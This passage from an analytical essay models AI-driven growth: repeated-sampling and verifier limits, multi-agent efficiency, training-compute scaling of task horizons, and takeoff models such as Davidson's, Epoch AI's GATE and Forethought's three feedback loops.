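Tadepalli reports 3.45. He then drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates. The 95% intervals were 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. Efficiency returns exceeded one in 56% of draws, capability returns did in 85%, and both did in 49%. He stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence and the data are too noisy to support a precise probability.

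In Tadepalli's results, efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws. This suggests that capability, which T^c × S leaves out, is growing faster than efficiency, which it includes. If so, the objection matters less for long-run growth than the Radford example suggests.

But the evidence on capability is thin. The exponent of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. If the fit also includes tasks of one to four hours, the exponent falls to 0.52 and capability returns fall to about 1.4. Combined with the full growth in time horizons, the higher exponent implies that the share of work only people can do shrinks 12.5-fold a year. A team that now has to do half of its work without AI would have to do only 4% without it a year later. This is hard to believe for research as a whole, because much research has neither the clear goals nor the automatic scoring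 of METR's tasks.

The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion. It still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task. He acknowledges that his criticism of the standard models therefore applies here too, but he finds the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for AI research as a whole.

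### Many attempts at the same job

Researchers can test whether repeated attempts make up for a weaker model by letting it try the same problem many times. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with automatic tests, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

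Extra attempts could also be cheaper than a better model. With the same agent software, five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

When Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts, models from the same family produced curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. This fits the idea behind T^c, because a sideways shift means the weaker model needs a fixed multiple of the stronger one's attempts to reach any given coverage. But for some tasks no multiple is large enough. All eight Pythia models failed to solve a single problem from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, in 10,000 attempts per problem. On the same problems, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters almost always solved more than the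 8-billion-parameter version with the same number of FLOPs, whereas the smaller model did better on three sets of mathematics problems.

Coverage overstates useful output when nobody can tell which attempt is right. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 lifted the 8-billion-parameter model's coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. Brown and colleagues tried choosing among the attempts with majority voting and with reward models, which are trained to score answers. The best of these methods picked the right answer for 40.5% of problems with 100 attempts and 41.4% with 10,000.

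Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived a formula for the limit that an imperfect checker sets. If attempts at a given problem are independent and the user picks at random among those that pass, the chance of ending up with a right answer after N attempts is

P = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the chance that an attempt is right and passes the check, and s is the chance that it passes, right or wrong. As N grows, P approaches a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right.

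Suppose the bug-fixing company's weak model correctly fixes a certain kind of bug in 10% of attempts, and its tests accept every good fix but also 10% of bad ones. Then a is 0.1 and s is 0.19. Ten attempts raise the chance of a good fix from 10% to 46%, but more attempts can never raise it above 53%. A better model that succeeds 60% of the time on its first attempt stays ahead, however many copies of the weak one the company runs. For harder bugs, which the weak model fixes in only 1% of attempts, the limit is 9%. To raise the 53% limit to 90%, the tests would have to accept no more than about 1.2% of bad fixes.

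The same problem appears with real tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs, chose among them with one set of tests, and checked which were correct with a stricter set. Weaker models more often wrote faulty programs that passed the first set. Some of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the harm from faulty programs was counted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero if an error did more harm than a correct answer did good.

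Repeated attempts also tend to fail on the same problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems in 27% of attempts on average, so ten attempts per problem would solve 96% of the problems if all were equally hard. According to Iyengar, ten attempts solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to another model of similar strength helps less than it would if the two models struggled with different problems, since the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems have a correlation of 0.80.

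Better checking can recover part of the lost output. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) proposes combining several unreliable checkers to choose among attempts. But checkers can share mistakes too. On MATH-500, a third of wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges, and Iyengar found that answers accepted by a majority vote can be less reliable than those accepted by a single judge working alone. The same was not true on the GPQA science questions.

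### Copies that work on one project

Agents can do better than repeated independent attempts because they test their work and build on the results. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, measured this advantage on 14 open-ended problems, with sessions of up to 100 million tokens. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts the odds of winning into points. The best of ten independent attempts beats a single attempt ten times out of eleven, on average, which is worth 400 points. Any tenfold increase in independent attempts brings the same gain.

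The agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, but they gained less as their sessions grew longer. On one programming contest problem, the best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents. Splitting the work into several sessions helped only up to a point. On a packing problem with a budget of 100 million tokens, three parallel sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355.

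The rule that twice the copies do twice the work applies to separate jobs, so these results don't contradict it. On a single job, an Elo gain measures how often the larger effort wins, but not how much better its result is.

Copies on the same project can also duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that built the same feature from the same code and got the same score. They then overlapped on the next feature too, although one had posted a note claiming it. In another run, with a budget of a billion tokens, the last improvement came after 231 million, and 98% of the final 1,500 sessions used no tools.

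Zhang and colleagues reduced this waste by having one agent assign different experiments to the others and by starting every agent with a fresh context. On one kernel-optimisation task, their system matched the final result of the best competing system with 93% fewer tokens. This is a gain in software efficiency, S, because the underlying model was the same. Fifteen workers finished the work about seven times as fast as one, so speed still rose less than in proportion to the number of workers.

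Other experiments also show that the benefit depends on the task. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents scored 21% higher than one agent on a programming contest problem, but no higher on a task that involved improving a small language model. Letting the agents communicate did not stop their progress from levelling off. *TIDE* (2026) found that parallel agents searching for problems in a set of documents or code kept finding the same obvious ones. Removing duplicates did not help, because it could not recover a problem that every agent had missed.

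Tadepalli's model accounts for duplicated work with an exponent, λ. Doubling research effort multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, which is about 1.4 for λ = 0.5. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical paper, compares many copies with one agent that thinks for longer. In the long run, the copies do better if the chance that they all fail is lower than the chance that the single agent fails even after thinking for a very long time.

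### Training compute and longer tasks

Time horizons give a rough measure of how training compute affects capability. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. The time horizon grew as training compute to the power of about 0.454, so ten times the training compute made it about 2.8 times longer.

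This estimate is based on 30 data points, many of them inferred from benchmark scores, and the gains appear to shrink for the largest models. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, found that task length increased fivefold across many developers' models and 3.2-fold across four GPT models. Those figures are higher partly because the larger models usually came out later and had better algorithms.

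If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the exponent of 0.454 implies that it lengthens horizons only twofold a year, whereas the post-2023 trend is 6.9-fold a year. Software would then account for about 65% of the growth in log points, instead of the 46% in Tadepalli's calibration, which takes its share from a period of slower growth. With a 65% share, his figure for capability returns would be about 4.9.

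One explanation for the power law is that long tasks contain more steps at which a model can fail. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), if every step must succeed and failures are independent, the horizon is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate per step. A model that fails 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing 69 in a row. If larger training runs halve the error rate, the model has the same chance of completing 138.

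Under the same assumption, extra copies are a poor substitute for a better model on long tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, but only a 25% chance for a two-hour task and a 0.1% chance for a ten-hour task. The table compares how many attempts this model would need for a 50% chance of success with how much more training compute a model would need to reach the same chance in one attempt. It assumes a perfect checker, equal runtime compute per attempt and the exponent of 0.454.

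| Length of task | Attempts by the weaker model | Increase in training compute | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2.4 | 4.6-fold | 0.6 |
| 10 hours | 710 | 160-fold | 1.3 |
| 100 hours | 9 × 10^29 | 25,000-fold | 6.8 |

For tasks slightly beyond the weaker model's horizon, c is in the range that researchers have measured. A 100-hour task would take the weaker model so many attempts that it could not do the task. The independence assumption exaggerates the difficulty, since agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but the calculation shows how a model that is only less efficient on shorter tasks can be unable to do longer ones.

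Checking intermediate results can greatly reduce the work needed. Suppose the user can divide the ten-hour task into ten one-hour parts and verify each one before the next begins. Each part takes two attempts on average, so the whole task takes the equivalent of 20 hours of attempts. Without these checks, a 50% chance of success takes 710 attempts at the full task, or the equivalent of 7,100 hours.

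### How far the formula reaches

A defender of the formula can reply that it only has to hold for each task separately, over a limited range. Brown and colleagues' results support this for software with good tests, and the same argument applies to formal proofs. If a weak model sometimes succeeds and the checker rarely accepts a wrong answer, more attempts can make up for less training. But MIRI reports that, for a given amount of training compute, adding runtime compute beyond some threshold brings no further improvement.

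The case for using more copies instead of a better model is much weaker for work such as choosing a research direction or designing a large system. It can take months to find out whether a choice was right, and copies of the same model are likely to prefer the same wrong option. Dividing such work into parts that can be checked may itself require the ability the weaker model lacks.

It also doesn't justify Davidson's tentative example, in which 100 billion copies of a model too weak to count as AGI produce as much as a billion AGIs. That might be true for tasks the weaker model can do, but an AGI could also do tasks that the weaker model may never succeed at.

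A forecast of 11-fold or 40-fold growth in AI output is therefore most defensible for work that models can already do and that people or software can check. For AI's total output, the forecast could be too low because the formula excludes tasks that only better models can do. It could also be too high because the formula doesn't account for how much less the extra work is worth when other tasks still have to wait for people.

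## What happens when AI output is reinvested in chips and research

The growth accounts so far have taken the growth of chips, training runs and software as given. But AI systems can also help design chips, run chip factories and improve algorithms. More AI output then makes all three factors grow faster, which raises AI output further.

### An economy that makes only chips

Epoch AI illustrates this feedback with an imaginary economy in which AI does all the work and the only product is computer chips. K is the stock of chips. A fraction q of them trains models and the rest runs them, so runtime compute is (1 − q) × K. Output follows the formula I × T^c with fixed software, and the economy turns all of it into more chips:

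dK/dt = (1 − q) × K × T^c

dT/dt = q × K

The first equation gives the number of new chips per unit of time. The second adds up the work of the training chips, as if developers kept extending one long training run.

Epoch AI plots the case with c = 1, q = ½ and starting values of 1 for both K and T. This case has an exact solution. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dK/dT = T, so K = (T² + 1)/2. Substituting this into the second equation gives dT/dt = (T² + 1)/4, which has the solution

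T = tan(t/4 + π/4)

The tangent becomes infinite when t reaches π, or about 3.14.

| Time | Training compute | Chips if c = 1 | Chips if c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 28 | 399 | 4.5 |
| 3.1 | 96 | 4,625 | 4.7 |

With c = 0, larger training runs don't help and the stock grows exponentially, doubling every 1.4 units of time. With c = 1, the first doubling takes 1.05 units, the second 0.65 and the third 0.43. In the exact solution, K grows with the square of T, so each doubling of K raises the growth rate by a factor of about 1.4. Epoch AI informally describes T as doubling whenever K does, which would eventually double the growth rate each time.

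For any c above zero, T becomes infinite in a finite time, because once T is large, K and dT/dt both grow in proportion to T^(1+c), and that exponent is greater than one. This happens at t = 5.4 for c = 0.5 and at about t = 22 for c = 0.1.

The unit of time depends on how productive AI is at the start. In the example, chips and training compute both initially grow at a continuous rate of 50% per unit. If AI could initially expand both by 10% a year, one unit would be five years, and the explosion would come after 16 years for c = 1 and 27 years for c = 0.5.

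### Which assumptions produce the explosion

Epoch AI acknowledges that the example is unrealistic, noting that its chips never wear out. But moderate wear only delays the explosion. If the economy loses chips at a rate of 30% per unit of time, the explosion for c = 1 comes at t = 3.8 instead of 3.1. The rate must exceed about 120% for the stock of chips to shrink to nothing before training makes AI productive enough to replace the losses.

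Scarce inputs are a bigger obstacle. Chip factories need land, minerals and specialised machines as well as work. Suppose the supply of these other inputs is fixed, and the number of new chips rises only with the power θ of AI work:

dK/dt ∝ (K × T^c)^θ

Growth then accelerates only if θ × (1 + c) is greater than 1. This requires θ to be above one half when c = 1, and above two thirds when c = 0.5. With θ = 0.6 and c = 0.5, ten times the AI work makes four times as many chips, and the growth rate gradually falls.

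The example also lets training compute replace runtime compute without limit. If training beyond T = 10 brought no further benefit, the economy with c = 1 would reach T = 10 at t = 2.7. From then on, the stock of chips would double every 0.14 units of time, which is exponential growth and so would not reach infinity at any finite time. The infinite value at t = π is therefore best read as a sign that some limit missing from the example must take effect by then.

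### Adding people and tasks

In the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson built for his 2023 study of takeoff speeds, people do nearly all the work at first and AI takes over one task after another. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model has separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute, and the outputs of all three determine how much capital and compute are available in the next step. A single software factor multiplies both training and runtime compute, so a better algorithm lets AI do more tasks and increases the number of AI workers.

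Davidson's central estimate was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 FLOP, and that 10^32 FLOP would be enough for AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. He called the ratio of these numbers the effective FLOP gap and considered anything from 10 to 10^8 plausible. How quickly developers cross the gap depends partly on the returns to research. From historical data, he estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending leads to about five doublings of hardware FLOP per dollar and 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. In his model, once AI can do 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" to its potential and spending grows faster.

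With these numbers, by the time anyone could train an AGI, there would be enough compute to run about 10 trillion of them at 10^16 FLOP/s each. Davidson therefore assumes developers can use spare runtime compute to make up for a smaller training run. He thinks this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, possibly more. Including this trade-off made full automation arrive about five years earlier in his central scenario.

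The estimates of how long it would take to go from 20% to 100% show how much the feedback matters:

| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple extrapolation of human investment | 8 |
| Full model without AI doing research or other work | 12 |
| Full model with AI automation | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

In 80% of the simulations that reached full automation before 2100, the transition took between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median date for full automation was 2043, which moved to 2034 when Davidson used training requirements with a median of 10^31 FLOP. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly later medians, with AGI in 2045 after a transition of 3.6 years. All these dates depend on inputs from 2023, and later revisions with faster growth in effective compute make them mainly of historical interest. The acceleration is more instructive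 than the dates. In the median simulation, the doubling time for software efficiency fell from 2.9 years a decade before full automation to ten weeks one year before it.

Critics have pointed to an assumption in the model's code, which derives the training compute for every level of automation from the AGI requirement and the FLOP gap. Suppose a user who thinks the hardest tasks are harder than expected raises the AGI requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and keeps the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10^32. The model then automatically lowers the requirement for 5% of tasks by a factor of 12, so rapid growth in AI investment starts about two and a half years earlier. If the requirements for the early tasks are held fixed, the transition takes 11 years instead of 8.6. A defender can reply that if difficult tasks are spread over a wide range of training compute, easy ones probably are too, but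 this is a guess, and few users will notice they are making it.

In Davidson's model, for a given AGI requirement, a slower transition brings AGI sooner because a wider gap lets weaker AI start speeding up research earlier. This holds only if nothing else changes. If the transition is slow because companies struggle to fit AI into their work, the same difficulty will probably limit how much weaker AI contributes to research.

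Davidson notes that the model has no separate input for training data, no delay between developing an AI system and using it, and no account of why anyone invests. After adjusting his forecast for some of these omissions, he generally expects the transition to take about 30% longer, but he also gives more weight to it taking under a year, in case AI progress is less smooth than the model assumes.

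### Letting investment respond

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds an account of investment. An imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. The planner chooses the split that gives people the most valuable consumption over time, so investment rises when AI becomes more useful and falls when it gets too expensive.

The planner also decides at every moment how much effective compute, D, goes to training. The size of the largest training run, C_T, then follows

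dC_T/dt = D

This is the same rule as in the chip economy, except that the share for training can change. Real companies train separate models, but *GATE* treats training as continuous because recent training makes up most of the total when budgets grow exponentially.

Each task j has a training requirement C_j. If the largest run has reached it, an AI worker doing the task needs a minimum amount of runtime compute, R_min. If the run is still too small, the worker needs

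R = (C_j / C_T)^m × R_min

up to some maximum multiple of R_min. The exponent m plays the role of c, and *GATE* puts it at 1 to 2, the range that Villalobos and Atkinson found for replacing training compute with runtime compute.

In *GATE*, I × T^c holds for each task only within a band of training compute. Suppose m is 2 and AI can use at most 100 times the minimum runtime compute. A training run smaller than a tenth of C_j can't produce a model that does the task. Between a tenth of C_j and C_j, doubling training compute quadruples the number of AI workers that the same chips can run. Beyond C_j, larger training runs no longer help with this task. If effective training compute grows tenfold a year, each task spends one year in the band. After that, further growth in output has to come from more runtime compute, better software or new tasks that enter the band.

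The chip supply also responds less freely than in the chip economy. *GATE* assumes that about 30% of computing hardware becomes useless or obsolete each year, and that expanding quickly raises the price of every chip. If the planner adds chips at a rate x, measured as a share of the existing stock per year, the average cost rises by a factor of

((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

With illustrative values of a = 1 and χ = 3, adding as many chips in a year as already exist costs 2.3 times the normal price per chip, and adding 2.3 times as many costs five times the normal price per chip. *GATE* uses values of χ above 2 because chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and depend on specialised equipment.

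Better software improves every chip in use, whereas better hardware improves only new chips. Software and hardware research both face diminishing returns and slow as they approach a limit. Halfway to the limit, measured in orders of magnitude, progress is half as fast as it would otherwise be. Heat also limits total computation, and *GATE* puts this limit at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. The 15 million H100 equivalents in use at the start of 2026 could perform about 5 × 10^29 FLOP a year, so total computation could still grow about 400-million-fold. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, it would reach the limit in about 17 years.

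*GATE* shares some of the Full Takeoff Model's weaknesses. It still leaves out data, keeps the list of tasks fixed, and uses a single number to represent software at every scale, which conflicts with evidence that some algorithms help mainly in large models. *GATE* also omits productivity growth unrelated to AI. The planner is another strong simplification, because companies can't foresee the future or collect all the benefits of their research. Epoch AI responds that the planner provides a benchmark without guesses about future market structures. Users can add uncertainty about how much compute automation requires or make the planner undervalue research, and both changes tend to slow investment.

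### Software, chip design and chip production

The Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* combine several kinds of feedback that could begin years apart. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates them into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and methods of running models. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine raw materials, build factories and produce more chips.

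In the decomposition, the software loop raises S, and the chip production loop raises I and T. The chip technology loop also raises I and T if FLOP/s improve along with everything else.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a model, about 3 months | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Changing factories and making chips, many months | 65% | 10^6 |
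| Chip production | Building factories, years | 80% | 10^5 |

These are Forethought's rough estimates, and they assume that regulation or conflict doesn't interfere. The chance of acceleration rises to 75% with the first two loops and 90% with all three. The room for growth is the factor by which effective compute could increase, and for chip production it counts only energy captured on Earth. Software will probably come first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies can record their own researchers doing it. Chip production will probably come last because it needs capable robots, even though it has the best chance of accelerating.

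A loop accelerates by itself if each doubling of its input more than doubles its output. For software, suppose each doubling of cumulative research brings r doublings of efficiency, and AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. More efficient software lets those chips run more AI researchers, so the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to efficiency^(1 − 1/r), which is constant when r = 1.

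Forethought cites an estimate of r = 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, for research done by AI alone. The table shows what this range implies if the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Time for each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | about 4,500 years |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 1.6 years |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 8 months |

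The range includes both a loop that stops almost at once and one that transforms AI within a year, so we learn little from the central value. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for efficiency is also too close to one for us to know which outcome to expect.

The time needed to train new models makes the fastest case implausible. With r = 3.6, the tenth doubling would take about a day, far less than the three months of a large training run. Developers could use shorter runs, but a one-month run on the same chips uses a third of the training compute of a three-month run, which lowers output per FLOP by a factor of 1.7 if c is 0.5. Improvements that work without retraining, such as better methods of running models, avoid the training delay.

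For chip technology, Forethought uses the historical rate, at which each doubling of research doubled FLOP per dollar about five times. That research includes laboratories and equipment as well as researchers, so the return to AI research alone is lower, and returns will fall as chips approach physical limits. For chip production, if robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, twice as many robots build twice as much, and any improvement in their design makes growth accelerate. Scarce minerals could prevent this, although innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

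Forethought considers it plausible that, with all three loops running, AI progress would start no faster than it was in 2020 to 2024 and accelerate only later. Alternatively, software progress could surge, then fade after about three orders of magnitude, with the slower chip loops following years later.

### Whether researchers can do without experiments

The software loop could fail even if AI replaced every researcher, because testing ideas also requires compute. How much this matters depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research work and experimental compute.

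Suppose a laboratory gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, and initially depends equally on both. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute (σ) is 0.5, its research effort only doubles, however good the new researchers are at their part of the work. If σ is 2, careful choice and design of experiments can replace much of the missing compute, and research effort rises about 270-fold. When σ is below one, software progress can't keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips unless new ideas get easier to find. New ideas are unlikely to get easier to find, because research by people alone would then already have been accelerating.

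Spending by OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 supports two contradictory estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which implies a σ of about 2.6. But an experiment close to the size of a frontier model became more expensive, because frontier models grew faster than the price of compute fell. If researchers need experiments of that size, the same spending implies a σ of about −0.1. This elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is well within the margin of error of zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

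The second answer seems closer to how AI research works. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that the largest algorithmic gains appear only at scale, which suggests that small experiments can miss important advances. However, the data are weak. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they used for experiments, so the calculation assumes a fixed ratio of experiment compute to training compute, based on OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments almost constant, which could produce the low estimate by itself. AI systems doing research might also become better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

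The case σ = 1 lies between these, and here each tenfold increase in researchers raises research effort by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI in which ten times the researchers would produce 4.7 times the research effort, and each doubling of effort would eventually bring 0.95 doublings of training efficiency. Together, these estimates imply that each doubling of research labour would bring only 0.64 doublings of efficiency, too little for the loop to accelerate.

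But this result depends on c. If the same advances also reduce the compute needed to run models, each doubling of efficiency raises AI output by 1 + c doublings. A doubling of AI research labour then eventually leads to 0.95 doublings of AI output if c is 0.5, and 1.27 if c is 1. The loop would accelerate only if c were above about 0.57, which is in the middle of the uncertain range, and stayed above it as software improved.

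### The effect of a compute slowdown

There is little sign that AI-built chips already drive growth. If feedback loops through chips were dominant, the chip supply would be accelerating, but quarterly additions have grown more slowly since 2024 than in 2023. The supply could still accelerate later, since AI does not yet run chip factories, but for now growth in compute depends on how much people invest.

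Whitfill and colleagues examined what would happen to AI progress if that investment slowed. Their model takes the bottleneck to its extreme. Experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so a software loop can't run away, and slower growth in compute also slows software. They combine this with their power law, in which time horizons grow as effective training compute to the power of 0.454. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, it follows that

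growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (1 + ρ) × growth of compute

ρ is the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency that each doubling of experimental compute eventually brings. With ρ = 0.95, the continuous growth rate of time horizons should be 0.89 times that of compute. At OpenAI, the two rates were nearly equal from 2018 to 2025, which is close to the prediction.

The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the mechanism because research staff and budgets grew at the same time. The power law is also uncertain. It appears to level off for the largest models, though this may be partly because the larger Llama models trained on the same amount of text as the small ones. After Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, a single slope explained 95% of the variation within the model families, up from 91%.

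They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own compute spending projections, which imply slower growth from about 2028. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests, because more of the progress it requires would fall in the slower period. The proportional slowdown could be right even though the dates are probably too late. The dates extend a trend in which time horizons doubled every seven months, and progress since 2023 has been faster.

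Adding human researchers hardly changes the result, since halving compute growth then reduces the growth of time horizons by 45% instead of 50%. A large workforce of AI researchers could reduce the slowdown much more, but only if they could make progress without a matching increase in experiments.

A slowdown would affect every factor that multiplies into AI output. In the earlier account with c = 0.5, output grew 40-fold a year. If the continuous growth rates of runtime and training compute both halved while software kept improving at the same rate, output would grow 14-fold a year. If software also slowed in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, output would grow about 6-fold a year.
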